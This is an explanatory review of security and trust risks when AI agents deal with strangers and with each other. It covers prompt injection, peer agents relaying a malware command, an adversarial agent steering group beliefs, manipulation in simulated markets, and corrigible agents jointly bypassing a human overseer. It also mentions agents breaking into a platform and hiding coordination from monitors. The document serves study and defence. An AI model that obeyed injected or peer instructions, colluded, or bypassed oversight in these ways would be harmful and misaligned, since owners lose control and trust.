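# Security and trust risks when AI agents interact with each other and work in social settings

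## How AI agents come to deal with strangers and with each other

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model plans and takes actions over several steps, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. A chatbot only replies to the person typing to it, while an agent can send emails or delete files itself. Some people now leave agents running all day with their own accounts on ordinary chat and email services, so anyone who has the address can write to them, and so can other agents. An agent's owner is the person who sets it up and has authority over it. Everyone else who can reach it is a non-owner and has no authority over it. Most of the risks in this field begin when an agent gives a message from a non-owner, or from another agent, more weight than the sender deserves.

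OpenClaw is an open-source framework for running a personal agent on one's own machine. It is a good example of how such a system works because most of its parts are text files that anyone can read.

### The parts of an agent

An OpenClaw agent consists of a language model, which the owner chooses, and a program called the gateway, which runs continuously. By itself, the model turns text into more text and keeps nothing from one call to the next. The gateway connects to WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord, Signal, iMessage, Slack and other services, and passes incoming text to the model. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, the gateway runs the tool and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next step. This repeats until the model produces a final reply.

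At the start of a session, before the model reads any message, OpenClaw places several instruction files in the prompt. AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, SOUL.md sets the persona and tone, and USER.md records the owner's preferences. Under the default instructions in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, the agent may freely do "anything the user asked for", including sending messages and posts on the user's behalf, but it should ask before any public or outbound action that the user did not request.

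OpenClaw also stores an agent's memory in files. MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions, and a separate file holds each day's notes. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model remembers only what is saved to disk. The agent can edit these files. In February 2026, when Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested OpenClaw agents live for two weeks in *Agents of Chaos*, the agents could also rewrite their own operating instructions during a conversation. So if someone talks an agent into writing down a new rule, the agent may load that rule when it starts work the next day. OpenClaw now keeps some record of provenance, meaning where a piece of text came from and who authorised it, and leaves out memory files that it has recorded as untrusted.

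An agent with only these parts would sit idle until someone wrote to it, so OpenClaw adds a "heartbeat". In the version that Shapira and colleagues used, the gateway woke the model every 30 minutes with a prompt to work through a checklist in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. If nothing needed attention, the model returned a fixed code word, which the gateway suppressed. Otherwise the agent could answer an email, run a script or message its owner. OpenClaw has since retired that file. Its *Heartbeat migration* describes an ordinary scheduled job named "Proactive check", created at first setup, which normally runs every 30 minutes, waits until the agent is idle and reports to the owner by direct message. Owners can add other scheduled tasks, and OpenClaw's *Automation* gives the examples of a daily report at nine o'clock and a reminder in twenty minutes.

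A persistent agent runs continuously, keeps memory between conversations and can act without a fresh request. OpenClaw's template suggests that the agent check unread email and social media mentions, among other things, several times a day, so strangers write a good part of what it reads while its owner is away. How much an agent does without being asked depends on the model. Shapira and colleagues were surprised at how seldom their agents acted on their own. People started most of the actions, and the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even after being told to act autonomously. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, which newer models have since overtaken, so the finding may not hold for current agents.

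### One message, from arrival to action

Suppose an agent is in a Discord group with its owner and several of the owner's colleagues. One colleague mentions the agent by name and asks it to post the latest client figures.

Before letting the message through, the gateway follows the rules in OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*. It checks whether the group and the sender are on its lists of approved groups and senders, and then whether the message addresses the agent. By default, a stranger who writes privately gets a pairing code, and the gateway ignores the message until the owner approves the sender.

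The gateway then picks the conversation, or session, that the message belongs to. OpenClaw's *Messages* explains that each group has its own session, while all direct messages share one main session. If the agent is already working in that session, the new message goes straight into the running job by default. The gateway then assembles the prompt, adding earlier group messages that did not trigger the agent and putting the sender's name before the new message. History and forwarded text go in as blocks labelled "untrusted". The model reads the prompt and, if all goes as the colleague hopes, calls a tool to find the figures and then posts them.

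The agent also has to determine who is speaking. The gateway identifies the account that sent a message, but the model receives a name, and Shapira and colleagues warn against confusing displayed identity with verified authority. OpenClaw lists matching senders by name among its dangerous settings for the same reason. The approved list controls who can trigger the agent, but by default it does not filter quoted replies or thread history. If an approved colleague quotes a stranger, the stranger's words can reach the model even though the gateway would refuse the stranger's own message.

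The agent must also work out what the person messaging it may ask for, and the software gives little help. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority its owner has delegated to it. The agent must therefore infer from its instructions whether a colleague may have the client figures, and the default wording of those instructions assumes there is only one user.

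The whole group will read the agent's answer to the colleague. The template helps by barring the agent from loading MEMORY.md in group chats. Private messages can also expose information, because they share one session by default. If the owner approves a second person, that person writes into the same conversation as the owner, with the owner's earlier messages still in it. An earlier version of the local setup program separated senders automatically. The current one leaves the shared default in place, and OpenClaw's audit tool recommends separation if it detects several people writing. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an agent with the message tool can also, by default, send messages to other conversations and other chat services.

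### Instructions and data in one stream

Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, by the researchers who ran the live test, describes the files as a scaffold that gives a model identity and memory without hard-coding either. That makes an agent easy to set up and change, but it also means that the owner's rules take the same form as everything else the model reads. The model receives the instruction files, the group's chatter, the colleague's request and the text of any web page it has fetched as one long sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes language. Markers show where one part ends and the next begins, and companies train their models to give some parts more weight than others, but this learned tendency can fail. Database software can send a command and its data separately, so that a customer's name never runs as a command. The language models that agents commonly use have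 no separate channel for data.

Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker places text in something an agent reads, and the agent follows the text as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need to be able to message the agent. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* points out that an agent only its owner can message still reads web pages, emails, attachments and logs, any of which can carry instructions.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, gives the problem a more exact form. Let a principal be a source of instructions, and write pᵢ ≻ pⱼ when the agent should obey pᵢ over pⱼ in a conflict. The usual ranking is

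developer ≻ operator ≻ user ≻ environment,

where the operator is whoever deploys the agent and the environment is whatever its tools bring in. Most agents, Chu argues, implicitly give the environment high trust although it ranks last. Chu calls this "principal trust inversion" and traces to it every attack on the use of tools in a survey of 116 papers. Chu sorted the papers alone, so the tidiness of that result may owe something to the scheme. It does locate the fault, however, in the boundary between an agent and its surroundings more than in any particular wording of an attack. Peer agents, the other agents with which an agent exchanges messages, files or work, have no place in the ranking. Chu lists them separately and makes their trust depend on their role.

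Training a model to ignore every instruction that arrives from outside would make agents less useful, because they are useful partly for acting on such text. "Please pay this invoice by Friday" is information if the owner wanted a summary of the inbox, and closer to an instruction if the owner asked the agent to deal with the bills. The wording is the same in both cases, so the model has to guess from other text what the owner wanted.

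Software around the model can make the guess easier. OpenClaw wraps outside content in boundary markers and strips out strings that some self-hosted models would mistake for the start of a new speaker's turn. Models have also improved. The developers cite a public contest in 2026 with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios, in which attackers succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted only if the agent both carried out the harmful act and hid it from the user, so the rate of harmful acts was at least that high. Even a 0.5% success rate is significant when attempts cost almost nothing. If attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in 200 would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. On the same page, the developers cite published success rates above 80% against leading defences once human attackers adapt to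 them.

### Three settings

In the Discord group, one agent works among many people. It has one set of tools and one owner, but everyone in the group can try to steer it. OpenClaw's developers describe a shared Slack workspace where any approved sender can make the agent run commands or open files. They accept this arrangement for a company team whose members trust each other, provided the agent stays away from personal accounts, but they do not support it for people who might be hostile. The live test deliberately went against this advice, and twenty researchers found at least ten significant security breaches.

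A team of agents under one owner is a multi-agent system, meaning two or more separately addressable agents whose outputs can affect one another. Unless the owner confines them, OpenClaw agents on the same gateway can read each other's conversations and send each other messages. Owners set up teams to divide work, and sometimes for protection. One recommended pattern gives untrusted mail to a "reader" agent that has no dangerous tools, and passes only its summary to the main agent. This limits what a malicious email can do directly. But the main agent still receives a stranger's content, now reworded by another agent on its team, and the developers advise owners to restrict that handoff too.

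The remaining setting is the open one, where agents with different owners meet. One example is Moltbook, a social network for agents that registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks. No owner can reconfigure every agent there, as an owner can in a team, and an agent has no dependable way to learn what instructions another agent runs on or whether a person is typing in its place. Personal agents also move between settings. The same agent might answer a family group in the morning and negotiate with a shop's agent in the afternoon, using the same memory for both.

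### Security and trust

Security concerns access and control, and it fails when someone reads, changes or commands something without permission. Trust concerns reliance on what others claim. An agent misplaces its trust when it acts on a message because of who seems to have sent it, but the sender's identity, honesty or authority does not justify doing so. Either failure can occur without the other. A thief who copies a gateway's password breaches security without deceiving any agent. An agent that passes on to its owner a false report from another agent has misplaced its trust, even though nobody has gained access to anything.

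Misplaced trust often leads to a security breach because an agent has access that the people writing to it lack. If someone in the Discord group convinces the agent that they are its owner and asks for a private file, the agent can open the file and send it. The impostor uses the agent's permissions by deceiving it, without stealing a password or exploiting a flaw in its tools. Computer scientists have long called a program in this position a confused deputy.

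According to the OpenClaw trust model, most failures come down to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." The developers' defence is first to decide who may talk to the agent, then to limit where it can act, and only then to rely on the model, which they assume someone will manage to manipulate. They also close reports that show prompt injection alone, without a way around a login, a policy or a sandbox (an isolated environment for running commands). That is reasonable for a project that does not make the models, but it means a count of OpenClaw's confirmed vulnerabilities would reveal little about how often its agents trust messages they shouldn't.

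The order works best when the owner can say in advance which accounts deserve trust. It works less well with a peer agent. The gateway can confirm that a message came from the reader agent, but even if that agent is working exactly as its owner intended, the key sentence in the message could have come from a stranger's email.

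## When interaction creates a failure that no single agent has

Suppose the stranger's email contains a fake invoice. The reader agent summarises it, and the main agent pays. The owner wants to know whether the main agent would also have paid if it had read the email itself. If so, the owner needs a more careful model. If it paid only because the request came from a teammate, a more careful model may not help much, and the owner should look at the handoff between the two agents.

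*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and found that researchers often leave this question open. It classifies failures by the role interaction plays in them, as inherited, amplified, composition-induced or structurally multi-agent. To find out which applies, a tester can usually remove the interaction, keep everything else as similar as possible, and run the test again. In the invoice case, that means giving the email directly to the main agent.

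If the main agent pays about as often when it reads the email itself, the team has inherited the failure from one of its members. The same comparison works for dangerous abilities. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites results from Anthropic in which coordinated groups of agents found about as many software flaws as agents working separately, after adjusting for how much text each arrangement processed.

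An amplified failure can happen to one agent, but interaction makes it more likely, more widespread, longer-lasting or more harmful. If the main agent sometimes pays after reading the email itself, and pays far more often after reading a teammate's summary, the handoff has amplified the failure. Errors can also build up along a chain. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite they tested whether the model could still answer factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. One model did all the rewriting, so the experiment doesn't show whether separate agents would do worse than one agent rewriting the text eight times.

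A composition-induced failure disappears when a tester separates the agents or steps. Yang and colleagues give the example of an attack split into pieces that look harmless and do harm only when combined. Its designers tested individual pieces as well as the combination, so they could show that the combination caused the harm. Privacy can fail in the same way. One agent may tell a colleague that its owner is away on Thursday morning, and another may ask the front desk to expect a taxi to the hospital. Each message might be acceptable on its own, but anyone who sees both can guess that the owner has a medical appointment.

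A failure is structurally multi-agent if it can exist only among several agents. Suppose a company requires three agents to approve each payment independently, and two of them secretly coordinate their votes. A lone agent cannot collude, so testing one agent by itself would not detect the problem. The tester has to keep the group and change how the agents interact, for example by blocking messages between the two agents and checking whether they still vote alike.

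Of the 21 evaluations in the review that studied inherited or amplified failures, only six included a single-agent run. Without one, researchers can't tell whether an attack that succeeded against a team exploited an ordinary weakness of one model.

### What researchers predicted in 2025

Hammond and colleagues published their report in February 2025, when groups of advanced agents were still rare. They described three kinds of failure. Miscoordination is when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, conflict is when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and collusion is when agents cooperate where they shouldn't, as in a market or an exam. They warned that making each agent faithful to its owner would not prevent conflict between agents whose owners disagree. They also warned that errors tolerable in one agent could compound across a network, and that groups might develop dangerous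 capabilities or goals "that cannot be ascribed to any individual".

In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (first posted in May 2025 and since expanded), Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues call the security of multi-agent systems "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. They deliberately included threats that the structure of these systems makes possible but few people had yet observed. They also argue that reading every message may not be enough to catch such threats, because agents could hide their coordination in ordinary-looking text.

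By August 2026, Anderson could point to incidents that fit both sets of warnings, including OpenAI agents' break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the Hammond report, but he cautions that the OpenAI agents would probably not have found their shared message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Contact with other agents may have made their behaviour worse without starting it. The 2025 warnings gave no rates or dates, so they are more useful as a guide to what to test than as forecasts.

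### Two checkers with the same flaw

Owners sometimes add a second agent to check the first. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each checker misses 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1% of attacks. If they share the same flaw, they miss the same attacks, and the pair can miss the full 10%. The general formula is

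P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is each checker's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, nearly four times the rate for independent checkers.

Adding more checkers does not necessarily solve this. Suppose every copy of the model has the same blind spot, which covers 5% of attacks and accounts for half of each checker's misses. The joint miss rate then cannot fall below 5%, however many copies are used. An attacker who discovers the blind spot can raise that rate to 100% by sending only attacks that fall within it.

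A correlated failure occurs when several agents fail in the same way because they share a model, a source or a context, even if no agent intends it. Hammond and colleagues expected these failures to be common because few organisations can afford to train the most capable models, and those models learn from overlapping data. Yang and colleagues add shared instructions, shared search tools and a single poisoned source as other causes.

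Agents that begin with independent views can also lose them by talking. *POIROT* (2026) asked the agents in a multi-agent system to identify which component had caused a failure. When they read each other's assessments before voting, they became more unanimous in all nine configurations but no more accurate. In one system, Trading Agents, sharing assessments turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 49–50% of cases and never did the reverse. The agents kept their own suspects but added those of their peers, so the group settled on the most visible component. Agents can't verify their answers to this kind of question as they talk, so the effect may be weaker in tasks where they can, such as arithmetic. Still, the result is a reason to collect votes before discussion and to be wary when one agent vouches for another. In the live test of OpenClaw agents, for example, two agents confirmed each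 other's flawed check.

### How one stubborn agent moves a group

Over several rounds of discussion, a single agent can pull a whole group towards its view. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a model of how people's opinions change in groups in 1990, and Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, applied it to language-model agents. A "belief" here is the probability that an agent reports for an answer. In each round, agent i's belief changes as follows:

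bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)[αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)]

The starting belief sᵢ is what agent i believed before hearing from anyone. The agent's stubbornness γᵢ sets how strongly it is pulled back to sᵢ each round. A share αᵢ of the remainder goes to the agent's current belief, and the rest goes to its neighbours' beliefs. The weight wᵢⱼ is how much agent i trusts agent j, and each agent's weights add up to 1.

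Suppose three agents are discussing whether the invoice is genuine. The outlier gives this a probability of 1 and never changes its view. The other two are honest and start at 0. Both have γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, and they trust their two neighbours equally. After one round, each moves to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. Each now hears 0.2 from its honest neighbour as well as 1 from the outlier, so they move to 0.32 in the next round and 0.39 in the one after. They settle at 0.5, undecided about an invoice that each would have rejected alone.

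If the honest agents had no lasting attachment to their starting view (γ = 0), they would drift all the way to 1. Abedini and colleagues prove more generally that a single agent that never changes its view eventually brings all the fully agreeable agents connected to it to that view. It doesn't need a good reputation or any particular competence to do this.

When the honest agents share the same settings and everyone talks to everyone, their final belief is

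b = ψw / (1 − ψ(1 − w)), with ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α).

Here w is their trust in the outlier, and ψ measures their openness to their peers, which is 2/3 in the example. The formula shows what each of three changes would do to the example:

| Change to the group | Honest agents' final belief in the fake invoice |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Six honest agents instead of two, with equal trust in all neighbours | 0.25 |
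| Firmer honest agents (γ raised from 0.2 to 0.5) | 0.20 |
| Less trust in the outlier (w lowered from 0.5 to 0.1) | 0.17 |

Some firmness is essential, because with γ = 0, adding honest agents or trusting the outlier less only delays the takeover. But the formula doesn't depend on who is right, so firmness also makes agents resist an outlier that is correct. If the invoice were genuine and the outlier were the only agent that had phoned the supplier, the firmer agents would still stop at 0.20.

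The result also depends on how the agents are connected. If the outlier is at the center and the honest agents hear only from it, they end at 0.67 instead of 0.50. Many agent teams have this star shape, with one coordinator passing work and results between the others.

To see whether language models behave this way, Abedini and colleagues ran ten-round discussions with six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The agents answered 100 multiple-choice questions on common sense and 100 on choosing the right software tool, and reported a probability for every option in each round. The attacker received a wrong answer and instructions to keep defending it. The researchers fitted the formula to the agents' beliefs only after the discussions, and it accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model and the questions. When they fitted it to the first seven rounds and used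 it to predict the last three, it accounted for 77% to 97%. Beliefs usually settle within ten rounds, so predicting the last three is a fairly easy test.

The attacks were a stricter test of the theory. The researchers took questions that all the honest agents answered correctly without an attacker, then added an attacker and counted how often an honest agent began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. In groups of six, this happened 65% of the time when the attacker was at the centre of a star, 33% when everyone talked to everyone, and 24% when the attacker was at the edge of a star. This order matched the model's prediction. Because the count includes only agents that were right before they heard from anyone, it is also close to the comparison that Yang and colleagues ask for.

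Increasing the group from four agents to eight generally reduced the attacker's success, but did not offset the advantage of a central position. Telling honest agents to be stubborn and persuasive helped most models, but barely helped the smallest, Ministral 3 14B.

Reducing trust worked well until the attacker adapted. The researchers gave the agents ten warm-up questions, scored their answers and told each agent how far to trust the others. On Qwen3-235B, this cut the success rate of an attacker that was wrong from the start from 22% to 3%. An attacker that answered the warm-up questions correctly and then began to mislead succeeded 61% of the time. On GPT-OSS-120B, its success rate rose from 9% with no defence to 95% with it, because the honest agents had been told to follow peers with high scores. Rescoring the agents on a random fifth of the later questions reduced the 61% to 8% and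 the 95% to 15%. Scoring agents this way requires someone who knows the right answers and can set every agent's trust. The owner of a closed team might be able to do that, but nobody can on an open network like Moltbook.

### Can safe agents form an unsafe group?

Abedini and colleagues put a hostile agent in every group they attacked. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues make a stronger claim, that a group can fail even when every agent in it is safe. There is a proof of this for one safety property.

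An agent is corrigible if it lets people oversee it, correct it and switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, build on a 2017 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which an agent can act at once, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. The agent is unsure whether the action would do good. The human knows, so waiting has a benefit: the human will probably block a harmful action. But the human sometimes makes mistakes, so an agent that is confident enough prefers to decide for itself. If the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits when

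|μ| ≤ σ²/2β,

where β measures how erratic the human's choices are. With σ = 1 and β = 1, the agent waits as long as μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Now suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. Each would wait if the other agent were switched off, because 0.48 is below the threshold. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, and their joint value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the values of each campaign alone.

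Waiting carries a new risk, because the manager might run only the other campaign. If the second agent acts, the first expects −0.10 from acting and −0.18 from waiting. If the second waits, the first expects 0.41 from acting and 0.39 from waiting. The first agent does better by acting in either case. Once it acts, the second expects 0.10 from acting and 0.03 from waiting, so it acts too. Both bypass the manager, although each would have waited if it were the only agent. This is the game's only pure Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent could do better by changing only its own choice.

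The result doesn't depend on the agents being barely corrigible, as they are in this example. Agrawal and colleagues show that, when the other agent acts, the threshold applies to what an agent's own action would add. If we apply that rule to these campaigns, both agents acting remains an equilibrium whenever each values its own campaign at more than 0.3 and the other's at the corresponding negative amount. An agent on its own would still wait at any value up to 0.5.

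The proof also shows that agents that are corrigible alone are corrigible together, however many there are, if the value of both actions together is exactly the sum of their separate values. A small departure from that sum can break this guarantee. An agent with μ = 0.4 waits when alone, but if acting together brings a bonus of 0.15, its expected contribution rises to 0.55 and it stops waiting once the other agent acts. Conversely, an agent with μ = 0.6 would act alone, but a penalty of 0.15 for acting together lowers its expected contribution to 0.45, so it waits if the other agent acts.

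So individual corrigibility does not guarantee group corrigibility. The proof does not show how often real groups fail. It assumes that agents maximise expected value, choose at the same time, cannot communicate and know each other's beliefs. Language-model agents may not meet these assumptions. The failure also depends on the human making mistakes. If the human always picks the best option and the agents are certain of the values, waiting is never worse than acting.

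An earlier version by Agrawal and colleagues used a more dramatic example in which two countries' AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Each country gets 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act. But if one system expects the other to act, it also acts, because waiting would bring only 2. They present this as an illustration, and it falls outside the framework of their theorem. Real incidents can show agents influencing each other, but without a rerun in which the agents have no contact, it is hard to tell how much of the harm their contact caused.

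Interaction can also protect agents. Yang and colleagues point out that the same arrangement may raise or lower risk depending on the models, the roles and what the system is supposed to protect. In the invoice example, an honest agent left alone with the outlier would settle at 0.67. With one honest companion it would settle at 0.50, and with five at 0.25, if the companions have not made the same mistake about the invoice.

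## Experiments on how far agents believe other agents

A main agent believes another agent on its team too readily if it pays a fake invoice because that agent passed it on. Researchers test for this mistake by giving models the same command from different senders, putting a liar among their sources, or having them buy from sellers who gain from deceiving them. Newer models mostly do better than older ones, but an agent that resists one kind of deception may still fall for another.

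### The same command from a user and from a peer

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested in an isolated environment whether agents would run a command that installed malware on the computer they were using. The command reached each agent in text from the user, in a document the agent retrieved to answer an ordinary question, or in a message from a peer agent that had read such a document. The paper's first version, from July 2025, covered 17 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A later version covered 18 models and tried six variants of the attack by each route.

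| How the command arrived | Models that ran it, first version | Models that ran it at least once, later version |
|---|---|---|
| From the user | 7 of 17 (41.2%) | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| In a retrieved document | 9 of 17 (52.9%) | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| From a peer agent | 14 of 17 (82.4%) | 18 of 18 (100%) |

The 41.2% and 82.4% figures are shares of models, not the chance that an agent obeys. Eight models refused the user and obeyed the peer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did the opposite. Llama 3 8B runs the user's command in one of the paper's tables and resists it in another, so the number of models that obeyed the user may be six rather than seven.

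A bigger problem is that the two tests differed in more than the sender. In the first version's user test, the researchers asked the model to judge whether the text was malicious and to run the command only if it seemed safe. They didn't ask this of the peer agent. They told it that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations, which is close to telling it that its job is to carry out orders. These differences make it hard to accept Lupinacci and colleagues' claim that their design isolates trust between agents as the only relevant factor.

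In the later version, the user test consisted of the malicious prompt alone, and most of the gap disappeared. In the detailed results, agents ran the command in roughly 74% of attempts when it came from the user and 81% when it came from a peer. The order reversed when three of the models had only a network-diagnostic tool. All three ran the malicious command when it came from the user or a document, but none did when it came from a peer, because the receiving agent picked out only the part of the message it needed. With a more flexible tool, all three ran the peer's command too.

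These models date from 2025 or earlier. The newer *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) varied the sender of a request that appealed to authority, and agents acted on it at similar rates whoever sent it. This is evidence against agents being especially susceptible to requests from other agents, but it is still a concern if some senders have more authority than others, because the agents are ignoring that difference.

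### Noticing that a peer is lying

A model can also go wrong by believing a false report that contains no command. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on four scripted "scouts". Each scout reported part of the truth, but one also lied at a fixed rate. The researchers never told the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

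The scouts' reports overlapped, so the listener could in principle find the liar. If one scout says the northern road is fast and two others say it is slow, the first may be mistaken, but if this keeps happening, the listener should stop relying on that scout. Anthropic compared each model with a rule that averages every report and a rule that drops a scout as soon as two others have contradicted it. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy in the routing task, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models closed more of the gap between trusting everyone and identifying the liar, and the models' ranking held across four scenarios.

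Other scouts could always expose the lie eventually, which made the test easier. An agent dealing with a single supplier, however, may have to rely on that supplier to know whether an item is in stock.

Games with hidden roles are a less controlled test, in which all the players are agents and some have a reason to lie. In Blood on the Clocktower, a game similar to Werewolf and Mafia, a small evil team knows who its members are, while the larger good team has to work out whom to execute by sharing information, without knowing who is on which side. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus have played a few dozen games, with each player's private reasoning recorded.

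In one game, a player whom the good team had reason to trust cited a rule that doesn't exist. Three teammates gave the same rule as their reason for voting to execute a suspect, and none of them questioned it in private. The suspect happened to be the demon, so the good team won anyway. In another game, the demon deliberately misstated a rule to discredit an accuser. The other players were right to reject the claim, but they all repeated a faulty argument from the first player to reply instead of checking the rules themselves.

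Copies of one model might make the same mistake separately, and no comparison games had players decide without hearing each other. So these games provide examples of copying, but we can't tell from them how often it happens or how much of the agreement it explains. The evil players also cooperated poorly, although they knew whom they could trust. They shared useful information when their instructions suggested it but did little else to help each other.

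Games may overstate how suspicious an agent would be at work, since every player knows from the rules that someone is lying. An agent reading its owner's email gets no such warning. Games may also understate what a deployed agent could do about its suspicions, because a player can't telephone a supplier or ask its owner. A few rounds with fixed roles also don't show what happens when a sender behaves honestly for months before asking for money.

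### True reports that lead to an unsupported conclusion

Detecting lies is not enough to protect an agent, because true statements can also mislead it. *Lying with Truths*, from January 2026, presented Generative Montage, a method in which several agents select and arrange true statements so that a reader infers something the statements don't establish. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 14 models in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, using 1,090 rumours from Twitter discussions of six news events.

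One agent drafted an account from true fragments, another arranged it into posts, and a third checked the posts against the source records. A model acting as an analyst then read the posts and reported its conclusion about what had happened and its confidence in that conclusion. The researchers showed it the rumour only after it had reported, and asked whether the posts supported it. In one case, about the 2015 attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo, the posts placed a police officer at the scene early on and later reported his death. The analyst concluded that he was the first victim, although the posts did not give the order of the deaths.

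Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. The average was 74.4% for proprietary models and 70.3% for open-weight models. In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, at least half of all runs ended in acceptance after the analyst had reported a confidence of 0.8 or more. Acceptance depended heavily on how the posts were arranged. On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, it was 77.0% with the full method and 26.8% when a single agent wrote the posts from one prompt.

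These figures count unsupported conclusions, some of which may be true or reasonable. For the Germanwings crash, the posts reported that the plane had lost radar contact and gave a timestamp of 9:39, and the rumour was that it had vanished from radar at 9:39. Many people would draw the same conclusion. The Charlie Hebdo inference is much weaker, and the overall rate includes both kinds of case.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether a group would correct the error. Five analysts read the same posts separately, and the group accepted a rumour if most of them did. Acceptance stayed above 50% both with this vote and when another model judged the posts and the five reports together. The voting result is not very surprising, because voting helps only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If each analyst has a 70% chance of accepting a given rumour, a majority of five will accept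 it about 84% of the time, even if their errors are independent.

Looking for unusually persuasive posts doesn't solve the problem either. Removing the post that had moved the analyst most on its own lowered the analyst's belief more than removing a random post. But in artificial worlds where the researchers knew every fact, honest and well-supported accounts produced similar patterns. A monitor that checked whether any single post directly supported the claim worked better. In four models, telling the analyst the monitor's result raised its accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points.

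### Buying from sellers who cheat

An agent in a market should be more careful, because the other side wants its money. For *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a simulated market in which some agents shopped for customers and others represented restaurants or contractors. Each shopping agent had to find the cheapest business that met all its customer's requirements. To test manipulation, the researchers added fake awards, fake customer reviews, scare stories about competitors or prompt injections to the businesses' descriptions.

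Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although a strong prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, did much worse, and prompt injection often led them to send every payment to the dishonest business. The two smaller models were especially vulnerable to invented awards and reviews. This vulnerability matters for trust because a fake award works only if the agent believes it, while prompt injection can work without persuading the agent of anything.

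Even agents that resisted lies did not choose carefully among offers. Every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60–100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. Sonnet 4.5 chose the first offer every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses in such a market would gain more by replying quickly than by improving what they sell.

The manipulations in that test were also familiar. Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, tried stranger ones on an agent selling coffee beans. The seller valued each bean at $4 and the buyer at $8, so both gained at any price in between. When GPT-5.1 negotiated with itself for 1,000 rounds without special tactics, neither side made a deal that left it worse off. The researchers then used 2,500 Wikipedia articles to generate about 30,000 tactics for the buyer, many based on absurd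 pretexts, such as an invented treaty that capped the price of beans. Against these tactics, Gemini 2.5 Flash sold at a loss in 0.2% of negotiations, GPT-5.1 in 0.5% and Qwen3-4B in 17.1%.

These loss rates are averages over all the tactics, and a real buyer could keep reusing the ones that worked.

More recent models still have trouble looking after their users' interests. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* had GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash schedule meetings and buy products for a user. They completed nearly every task but often settled for much less than they could have obtained. Recording only whether the agent completed the purchase would not have revealed this.

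### Why agents believe too much

One explanation is that training teaches models to help whoever is talking to them. Anthropic points out that most applications test models on following a user's instructions, which gives the models little experience of people who want to exploit them. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can affect a negotiation, in which a friendly model may reveal its owner's private information without being asked and give way at the first sign of resistance.

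Training could also make an agent defer to any agent that seems to be in charge. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) had one agent make requests that another should refuse, and varied which had the higher status. The lower-status agents complied more often. Some of the requests were mild, such as for a dirty joke, so this doesn't show that rank alone would get an agent to install malware. But it may help explain the peer test by Lupinacci and colleagues, in which the agent's instructions cast it as a subordinate. An agent's own role may affect it more than the sender's name, which would also fit the finding that agents respond similarly to different senders.

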